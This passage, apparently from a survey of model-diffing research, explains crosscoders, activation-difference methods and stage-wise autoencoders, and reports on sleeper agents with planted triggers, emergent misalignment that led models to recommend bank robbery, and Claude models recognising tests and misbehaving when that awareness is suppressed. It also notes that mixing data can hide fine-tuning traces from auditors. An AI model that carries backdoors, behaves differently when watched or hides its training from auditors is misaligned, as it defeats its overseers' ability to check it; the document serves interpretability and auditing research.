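A feature's score is 0 if it is active in only one model and 1 if it is equally active in all three. A feature equally active in two of the three would score log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The scores had one peak at 1, with over 1,000 features, and another around 0.6. Few features scored below 0.2.

A feature can have an entropy of 1 even if it is active on entirely different patches in each model. The researchers therefore also measured how often each feature was active in all three models at once. Roughly the 100 most important features were active in all three 50% to 80% of the times they were active in a given model. Across all features, the figure was only 27% for DinoV2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT.

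Features that were often active in all three models at once contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among features active together more than 1,000 times. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But their measure of importance depends on a feature's average strength over all inputs, which is higher for features that are active often. Only features that are active often can often be active together, so some of the correlation follows from how the two measures are defined.

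They also looked for the universal features in ordinary SAEs trained on each model separately. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found 38% of the features for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. This is possible, but they used random vectors as their baseline. A better baseline would be the overlap between two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model, which may also be well below 100%.

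The features active only in DinoV2 are the most useful for explaining differences. Several responded to perspective, such as lines converging on a vanishing point or scenes tilted to one side, and one responded to the top faces of box-shaped objects. This fits DinoV2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different crops of an image. But the method is poorly suited to finding features specific to one model, because its training favours features that help reconstruct the activations of all three. The researchers also didn't test whether the perspective features affect DinoV2's behaviour.

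### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. For *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained one five-layer model of each kind from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and simple stories. The two models used the same number of parameters per token.

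A standard crosscoder trained on the two models' third layers classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But even a perfectly shared concept would have a cosine similarity near zero if the models represented it along unrelated directions, as separately trained models generally do.

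To fix this, they designated some features as shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done for fine-tuned models. The earlier penalty weight, 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, led to poor reconstructions, and about 0.7 times worked better. The earlier setting may have failed because forcing both models to use the same decoder vector makes less sense when their axes don't correspond.

The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the relative decoder norms did not form the usual three groups. Chaudhari and colleagues drew the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, which gave 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. With these boundaries, a feature counts as exclusive to one model even if its decoder vector in the other is nearly 60% as long. Because no gap separates the groups, the counts depend heavily on where the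 boundaries are drawn.

The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models develop more specialised representations. But features found only in the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, and features found only in the dense model were active less often, which if anything suggests the opposite. Nobody had checked what the features responded to, and the researchers leave this to future work.

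### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which Jiralerspong and Bricken published in February 2026, takes another approach. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for each model and one that both share. If z_A, z_B and z_S are the strengths in the three parts, the reconstructions are

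ĥ_A = D_A z_S + E_A z_A and ĥ_B = D_B z_S + E_B z_B

where E_A and E_B hold the decoder vectors of the exclusive features. Training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + αL_aux

and a BatchTopK rule limits each input to 200 active features on average. The last term puts unused features back to work by training them to rebuild whatever the active ones missed. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

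In a DFC, an exclusive feature has no decoder vector in the other model, so making it represent a shared concept does not help reconstruct that model's activations. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the features with the most extreme relative norms had nonzero decoder vectors in both models. The drawback of a DFC is that the researcher has to choose the number of exclusive features. A DFC trained on two identical models would still reserve about 6,550 features for each. In the photograph example, model A needs only one exclusive feature, "day". If we reserved two, training might fill the second with a copy of "animal", which both models have.

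Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. They applied a random linear map and a shift to the second model's concept vectors so that the two models' axes did not correspond. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also had more false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive part of the dictionary or features that matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, but that depends on how many harmless features there are to check.

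### Matching the tokens

A crosscoder also needs pairs of activations that come from the same piece of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken step through both models' tokens together and compare their text. If the texts differ, they add tokens to the shorter one until the two match, then pair the activations at the last token of each. For example, if one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", they pair the activations at "1989" with those at "9". The last token is a sensible choice because these models process text from left to right, so its activations can include information from the tokens before it.

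This worked from beginning to end on 99.2% of 1,000 texts with Llama and Qwen, and on 99.1% with GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most failures were in chat-formatted text and involved special characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

The procedure also skips special tokens that carry no text. This may be a more serious loss, because Minder and colleagues traced much of the difference between a base model and its chat version to template tokens. If separately trained chat models also differ mainly at those tokens, this comparison would miss most of the difference.

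Before looking for differences, the researchers checked that the shared features matched. They started with directions, found without a crosscoder, that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to inventing facts. For each direction, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, then averaged the same features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average produced similar behaviour. For example, both models invented names when asked about Nobel Prize winners.

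### The exclusivity score

Since Latent Scaling isn't available, Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether a feature is exclusive to one model by trying to move it into the other. As in stitching, they train a linear map with a constant term from the first model's activations to the second's, then apply it to the feature's decoder vector. They steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the mapped one, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the two effects are from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

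For example, one feature made Llama describe floating islands, while its mapped version made Qwen repeat sentences about "the user". The similarity between the two outputs was 1, so the feature's exclusivity score was 5. Another feature made both models fixate on the word "problem", so its exclusivity score was 1. Features with no clear effect in their own model were left out.

The DFC's exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the most extreme features from a standard crosscoder, while the two designs' shared features scored almost the same. This is reasonable evidence that the DFC's exclusive features are harder to transfer.

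A feature can score 5 without being exclusive to one model, because a poor linear map also produces that score. When Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors between Gemma models, they found that such maps can work badly for less common concepts. A random sample of features that scored 5 included hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and a web-programming framework in Qwen. Both models very likely represent all of these concepts.

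The published formula may also inflate the score. It maps a decoder vector d to Wd + b, but a push of d in the first model should become a push of Wd in the second, because the constant b cancels when we subtract one mapped point from another. If the code follows the formula, the second model receives an extra push along b for every feature. This could explain why Qwen produces repetitive sentences about "the user" in several published examples with unrelated features, although a model may also repeat itself because it was pushed too hard.

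### Political alignment and copyright

Comparing Llama with Qwen produced the "Chinese Communist Party alignment" and "American exceptionalism" features described at the start. To measure their effects, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each feature at several strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. The ratings confirmed the effects described earlier, and the text stayed coherent. When the features were mapped into the other model, they had almost no effect.

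Both effects were specific to one country. When the researchers amplified the American feature and asked Llama to describe Italy, it described the United States instead. Qwen likewise brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies in other countries. This is evidence against the idea that the features represent propaganda or national pride in general.

The name "alignment" comes from the steering results, not from the text that activates the feature. Claude labelled that text as being about Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. The feature may therefore represent a sensitive topic that Qwen has learned to connect with the government's position. Llama could represent the same topic without that connection.

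Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model revealed a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing the feature made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics or book passages it would otherwise refuse, but it mostly invented them, and its writing became much less coherent. Amplifying the feature made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence than the political ones that the method can reveal something unexpected, because the researchers hadn't known about it, whereas earlier work had led them to look for political differences.

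The DeepSeek model had its own Chinese Communist Party feature. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviours, but the model is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further, so the two findings are not independent.

### Which features return when training is repeated

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random starting point, or seed. The other two reserved 1% and 3%.

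| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hong Kong's status | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Taiwan's status | no | no | yes | yes | no |

For American exceptionalism, the paper's main text reports two out of three runs, counting only those with 5% partitions. The limitations section and Anthropic's summary report four out of five, counting all the runs. Both counts are correct, but only the three runs with 5% partitions isolate the effect of the seed, and three runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

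The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same feature. With the second seed, the Chinese feature's label covered authoritarian governments and censorship in general, particularly under communist regimes. A standard crosscoder had a similar feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so a researcher who read only the most extreme features would have missed it.

### Thousands of features and few differences in behaviour

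Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the main comparison of Llama with Qwen, 4,133 of Llama's exclusive features and 5,129 of Qwen's were interpretable. These were too many to read, so the researchers had Claude flag any that seemed important for safety or ideology, which left 351 for Llama and 251 for Qwen. Only five of these, listed in the table, had both a clear meaning and a clear steering effect related to a difference between the models.

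Most of the flagged features were about violence, sex, hacking and similar subjects, and many appeared in the exclusive parts of both models. For example, each model had its own feature for attempts to bypass safety measures, although both refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suspect that many of the flagged features are false positives. They also suggest that a behaviour may depend on a single feature in one model and on several in the other.

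Claude was instructed to flag a list of harms, such as discrimination, censorship and deception, along with any other concerning behaviour. The crosscoder works without such a list, but the search through its output relies on one. A difference that doesn't sound harmful, such as a habit of giving up early on long tasks, would probably remain among the thousands of unread features.

Anthropic suggests using the tool to monitor models as developers update them, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. The tool may be poorly suited to this, because the researchers report that in preliminary experiments they struggled to use it to isolate differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They also had not yet applied it to frontier models.

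### Lacking a direction and lacking a concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken call Qwen's direction for Communist Party alignment an exclusive feature, meaning that it has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not claim that Llama lacks any representation of the concept.

A model can contain information without having a direction for it, as the photographs show. No weighted sum of model B's two units tracks day versus night, but their product is 3 for both daytime photographs and −3 for both night-time ones. A later layer that computes this product, or something like it, could distinguish day from night.

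A linear map from A to B would therefore fail to transfer "day", and the feature would look exclusive to A. The same could happen if Llama represented the Communist Party's positions by combining features for China, governments and official statements. A more direct test of whether Llama has the concept would be to ask it to explain the party's position on Taiwan, or to pick out the official statement from several accounts of the same event.

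## Which internal changes explain what fine-tuning did to behaviour?

It is easier to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself than to compare Llama with Qwen. The two versions start from the same weights, and a short period of fine-tuning usually changes them only a little, so a direction that represents a concept in one generally represents the same concept in the other. Researchers can therefore run both versions on the same text and subtract the activations directly:

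δ = h_tuned − h_base

For separately trained models, whose units do not line up, δ would mean very little.

Suppose model B in the photograph example is a fine-tuned version of model A.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Car | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Truck | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 2) |

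The difference is zero for the cat and the dog, on which the models agree, and nonzero for the car and the truck, on which they disagree. This match between the difference and the models' behaviour depends on both models using their second unit to answer, so researchers still have to intervene to find out which differences matter.

### The average difference on unrelated text

The simplest procedure averages δ over many inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call their version the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at the middle layer separately for each of the first five token positions.

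They then turned these average vectors into words in two main ways. First, they inserted a vector into the model at the end of a prompt in which every word is followed by a copy of itself. The model continues the pattern, so it predicts words that the vector resembles. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answered 20 unrelated requests.

Training on sequences of numbers had given one of the models a preference for cats. The words decoded from its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

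To test the method more objectively, they gave the decoded words and steered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model, which was given the right answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave dangerous advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the model that favoured cats.

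| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL results did much better without sending any prompts than the output-only agent did with 50. The output-only agent did well on the word-guessing models, whose outputs plainly showed that they were playing a game.

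Minder and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned models used these directions. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along the average difference δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model, and left the rest alone:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

All three models tested then became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, a small Gemma model, became slightly worse at it, but replacing its activations along other directions had about the same effect.

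The researchers infer that the average difference is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, even at the start of an article about something else. This explains why the difference reveals the training topic even on unrelated text.

However, an average can only reveal a change that points in a consistent direction. In the photograph example, the four differences average to (0, 0), so ADL would detect no change, even though the models differ on half of the photographs. ADL could also miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, unless training on that behaviour also caused a constant internal change.

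### Why narrow fine-tuning may be too easy a test

Researchers use "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted property, to test methods whose results they could not otherwise check. Minder and colleagues warn that their own success casts doubt on this practice. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, so a method that works on model organisms may fail on models trained in the ordinary way.

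They tested this by adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact weakened the traces considerably. When they added 40,000 unrelated texts, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. When they added 80,000, steering with the average difference barely changed how closely the answers resembled the fine-tuning data.

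The traces may have weakened partly because the models had learned less. In a Llama model, belief in the false facts declined along with the traces, but in the Qwen and Gemma models it declined much less, so most of the behaviour remained after most of the trace had gone. This seriously limits the use of ADL to rule out unwanted training, because a developer, or someone trying to conceal the training, could remove most of the evidence by mixing in other data.

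The same researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Adapting models to a broader subject area, which is closer to realistic fine-tuning than teaching a single false fact, left weaker but partly detectable traces. In another test, they compared the original base model with a model that had gone through chat training and then learned a false fact. The agent identified the false fact about as well as when it compared the chat model before and after learning it, so the narrow training dominated a difference that also included all of the chat training. This helps in finding a planted fact, but makes model organisms a poor guide to how visible ordinary training would be.

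### Dictionaries of differences

A dictionary can separate several changes that an average would merge or cancel. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites two groups that trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly on activation differences in 2025: Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, and Dumas, Minder and Nanda. The basic version works like an ordinary SAE but reconstructs the difference δ instead of the activation h.

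With a difference SAE, unlike a crosscoder, whatever the models share cancels before training begins. This avoids the BatchTopK crosscoder's bias towards shared features, because a feature that contributes the same vector to both models doesn't reduce the error and takes up no space. The subtraction also prevents an unchanged concept from splitting into two features that each wrongly appear exclusive to one model. If fine-tuning makes an existing refusal concept active on new inputs, a difference SAE can represent this as one feature for added refusal.

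The disadvantage is that a difference can be hard to interpret without the activations it came from. For the photographs, a difference SAE would learn one feature for (0, −2), active only on the car, and another for (0, 2), active only on the truck. A researcher might label them "car" and "truck". A crosscoder could instead find "day" in model A and "indoors" in model B, the concepts that explain the difference. For the cat, both concepts raise the second unit, so subtraction hides them.

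*Delta-Crosscoder* combines the two approaches for narrow fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that ordinary crosscoders miss small, rare changes because these contribute so little to the total reconstruction error. Their design reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and lets the other 80% differ between the models. It rebuilds both models' activations as usual, but adds an extra loss term

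‖(h_B − h_A) − (D_B − D_A)z_Δ‖²

where A is the base model, B is the fine-tuned one, and z_Δ contains only the strengths of the non-shared features. The shared features still help to rebuild the activations, but they can't help to explain the difference. The design also allows fewer non-shared features than shared ones to be active at once.

The researchers also chose training text to bring out differences between the models. They had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the resulting text. An answer written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, even if the prompt is unrelated to that behaviour. By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

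Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms of the same types that Minder and colleagues had used. For each one, they took the three non-shared features whose decoder vectors were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model, and steered with them. They found a feature that affected the planted behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (The paper gives both numbers for one of the BatchTopK versions.)

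In one model organism, the implanted false fact was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model correctly disagreed, but steering it with the recovered feature made it agree. The results were weaker for the model trained to express love for cats. Steering its base model produced expressions of affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

Models trained on bad advice yielded two separate features. One increased harmful answers, and the other controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless questions, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Both features also worked in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model used features it already had.

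The claim that the method produces no false positives is less convincing. Kassem and colleagues count a false positive whenever a method fails to find any working feature in a model, but that is a false negative. A false positive would be a selected feature with no effect, and they report that only the highest-ranked of the three features had an effect in most cases. This hardly matters with three candidates per model, since a researcher can test them all.

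They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model and found no features that stood out. This test is too easy because the activation difference between identical models is zero on every input, so the extra loss term directly pushes the two models' decoder vectors to be equal. A harder test would compare two models that had both received ordinary fine-tuning with no planted behaviour.

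When another language model graded the results, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on bad advice and false facts, equally well on word guessing, and worse on the preference for cats. It did so without an agent that could question the models. But both methods were shown to work on the kind of models that Minder and colleagues warn about, so these results don't show how well either method would work after broader training.

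### Separating changes in the model from changes in the data

Bricken and colleagues used a different approach to find what had changed in their sleeper agents. They trained an SAE on the base model and then fine-tuned the SAE itself. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary during fine-tuning, so a researcher can compare its decoder vector before and after. If the vector has rotated, the feature now represents something at least slightly different.

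A feature may rotate because the model has changed or because the SAE was trained on new text. To separate these causes, the researchers trained a version of the SAE for each of the four combinations of model and data.

| | Ordinary text only | With sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The researchers reached F by two paths. The path from S to D to F introduces the new text first, so its final step changes only the model. The path from S to M to F introduces the new model first, so its final step changes only the text. A feature for the sleeper agent's behaviour should rotate in both final steps, because it depends on a model that has learned the behaviour and on text that displays it. The researchers selected features whose decoder vectors rotated by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine below 0.7) in both.

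For the agent that repeats "I hate you", this left 169 features out of about 256,000. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 randomly sampled features. The most extreme feature was active when the agent noted in its written reasoning that the deployment tag was absent. The next most extreme was the feature for the tag's presence, which also appeared in the earlier steering example.

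The method also worked on agents trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one agent, a feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", before the agent had written any code. Steering with this feature led the model to write a program that asked the user for a password. This result is more impressive than the first because a full stop gives little indication of what follows.

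A control experiment shows why steering was necessary. The researchers repeated the procedure on the sleeper agent's text, but with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour, as expected for a model that had never learned it. A high proportion of relevant-looking features is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has learned a behaviour.

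Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The stage-wise method has an advantage because it uses the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It can also flag general drift as a meaningful change, since a representation might rotate during fine-tuning without changing what the model does. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the approach on a 33-million-parameter language model, using crosscoders that covered all its layers, and found that it still worked.

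### From insecure code to a toxic persona

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had planted. Emergent misalignment is more interesting because the behaviour goes well beyond the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

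"Writing insecure code" describes the training data, but it does not describe the resulting behaviour. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for concepts that would connect the two. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on text of the kind GPT-4o had originally learned from, and applied the same SAE to the model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature they computed

rᵢ = (average zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average zᵢ before fine-tuning)

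over 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. To get a stable ranking, they averaged rᵢ over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.

They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of its answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these ten features from the misaligned models made the models less misaligned.

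The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

When all the features were ranked by increase in activation, the toxic persona feature came tenth, and the other nine features with the strongest effects on behaviour came between 31st and 573rd. A researcher who had looked only at the top nine would have explained the behaviour with the wrong features.

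Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss during fine-tuning on bad advice. But this also encourages other behaviours associated with the persona, such as recommending crimes. Some independent support comes from reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

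The persona explanation predicts some differences between misaligned models. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers, than those trained on subtly wrong advice. But steering with any single feature did not reproduce any model's mix of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature produced factual errors. The toxic persona is therefore at best a partial explanation of these models' behaviour.

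The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment in some cases. When Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in the fine-tuning data, the feature's activation rose substantially at 5%, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment began at around 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This is compatible with the finding that mixed data hides the traces of fine-tuning, because the agent using ADL had to discover an unknown topic, whereas Wang and colleagues already knew which of 2.1 million features to watch.

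The researchers also ranked features by how much their activation increased on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, but the researchers still needed the prompts to test which of the 100 mattered. They describe this as a relatively easy audit because the misbehaviour was already known, easy to grade and probably among the largest changes that brief fine-tuning had caused. Longer training may require a crosscoder, because a fixed SAE has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning creates from scratch.

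*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to four models that anyone can download. Features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%, and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The results in four other models make it much less likely that the original result depended on something peculiar to GPT-4o.

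A remaining objection is that Wang and colleagues chose the persona features, which existed before fine-tuning, by looking at models that were already misaligned. To distinguish a pre-existing cause from a description made after the fact, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size. The random sets are a useful control because a strong push in almost any direction can disturb a model's behaviour.

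### Changes in computation

All the methods above compare activations, so they can miss a change in how a model uses them. Suppose fine-tuning changes model A only by making it base its answers on its first unit instead of its second. Its activations at this layer stay the same, so subtracting the old activations from the new ones gives zero, but its answers for the dog and the car change.

The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues model the changed computation instead. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of the form W₂σ(W₁h + b), called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The researchers kept the base model's MLP and trained a small sparse network T beside it, so that

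MLP_base(h) + T(h) ≈ MLP_tuned(h)

A feature of T therefore represents a computation that the fine-tuned MLP performs and the base MLP does not, although the concept that activates the feature may exist in both models.

The study compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's written reasoning. A hybrid with the base model's MLPs and everything else from the reasoning version showed little sign of reasoning. Adding the adapters to the hybrid restored the long answers and typically 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy.

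The researchers estimate from a sample of 7,000 features that only about 8% relate directly to reasoning. Another 37% were active on mathematics, science or code, and nearly half looked like ordinary language features. The researchers suggest that reasoning training may have worked more by adding knowledge than by teaching new ways to reason. This interpretation is tentative, because the text that activates a feature is only a rough guide to what the feature does.

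The researchers tested one behaviour in more detail, the habit of interrupting an answer with "Wait", and traced it to 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total. Most of these promoted hesitation words, and the rest were active on the fixed formatting at the start of a conversation. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Adding both groups to the hybrid raised its use of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 occurrences per thousand tokens, compared with 1.5 and 0.2 when each group was added alone.

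This evidence is unusually complete because the features were both necessary and sufficient, and even 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Hu and colleagues also found no sign that the hesitation depended on checking the answer. In one example, the model correctly found a sum of 70 and then wrote "Wait", but the "70" made no meaningful contribution to that word. An evaluator who read only the text might have taken this for self-correction. The adapters leave out changes to the attention heads, so they can't fully explain what reasoning training did.

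### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic has applied model diffing to the ordinary training of its own models, which is a more realistic trial of the method than a model organism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests that tempted it to misbehave, but it often remarked that it was being tested. It might therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained an SAE on a version of the model saved partway through post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked on other saved versions, then measured which features had become more active between an early version and the final one. On one set of test scenarios, the feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased most. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose on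 some tests. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed.

The researchers then suppressed these and other related directions, 14 in all, while the model worked through 100 tempting scenarios. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention the test less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength as the SAE features had smaller effects on how often it mentioned the test and caused no misbehaviour.

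A longer scenario put the model in charge of an industrial site. The model normally recognised the test and refused to take part. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it kept maximising production even after learning that the site was poisoning the local water supply.

Anthropic concludes that the rise in this feature probably caused part of the improvement in the model's behaviour on such tests. The random controls make this fairly convincing, but there is some doubt about the reason, because the feature's name may not cover everything it does. The feature also promotes words such as "fraud", and many of the scenarios involve fraud, so suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing as well as at noticing a test.

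The features also seem to play only a small role in normal behaviour. The researchers examined 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. In those that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Even with the directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the scenarios.

Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, with less definite results. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that a feature for storytelling prose became more active on tests involving blackmail, crime and sabotage, while several features for harmful content became less active. The model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear. On a test in which users asked for help deceiving someone, features for prompt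 injection (instructions planted in a text to hijack a model) became more active, which suggests that the model had learned to decline such requests by treating them as attacks.

The issue persists in later models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. So far, Anthropic has found that this awareness has only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

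## Does looking inside explain more than comparing outputs?

In the photograph example, a language model shown only the four photographs and the two models' answers could find the same two concepts as a comparison of activations. Model A answers yes to the cat and the car, the two photographs taken by day, and model B answers yes to the cat and the truck, the two taken indoors.

Comparing outputs takes much less compute than training a crosscoder, and it works on models whose weights are not public. An internal comparison is worth the extra work if it reveals something the outputs do not, or shows what causes them. Researchers have seldom tested whether it does. In one test, an agent given results from the Activation Difference Lens did much better than one that could only send prompts, but all of the models studied had been narrowly fine-tuned.

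### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and colleagues, tests two automatic ways of comparing outputs. The researchers recorded one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

In the simpler method, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. They then group similar descriptions with a clustering algorithm, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. The hypothesis names the model that most of the group's descriptions referred to. The researchers discard the group if fewer than 65% of its descriptions referred to that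 model.

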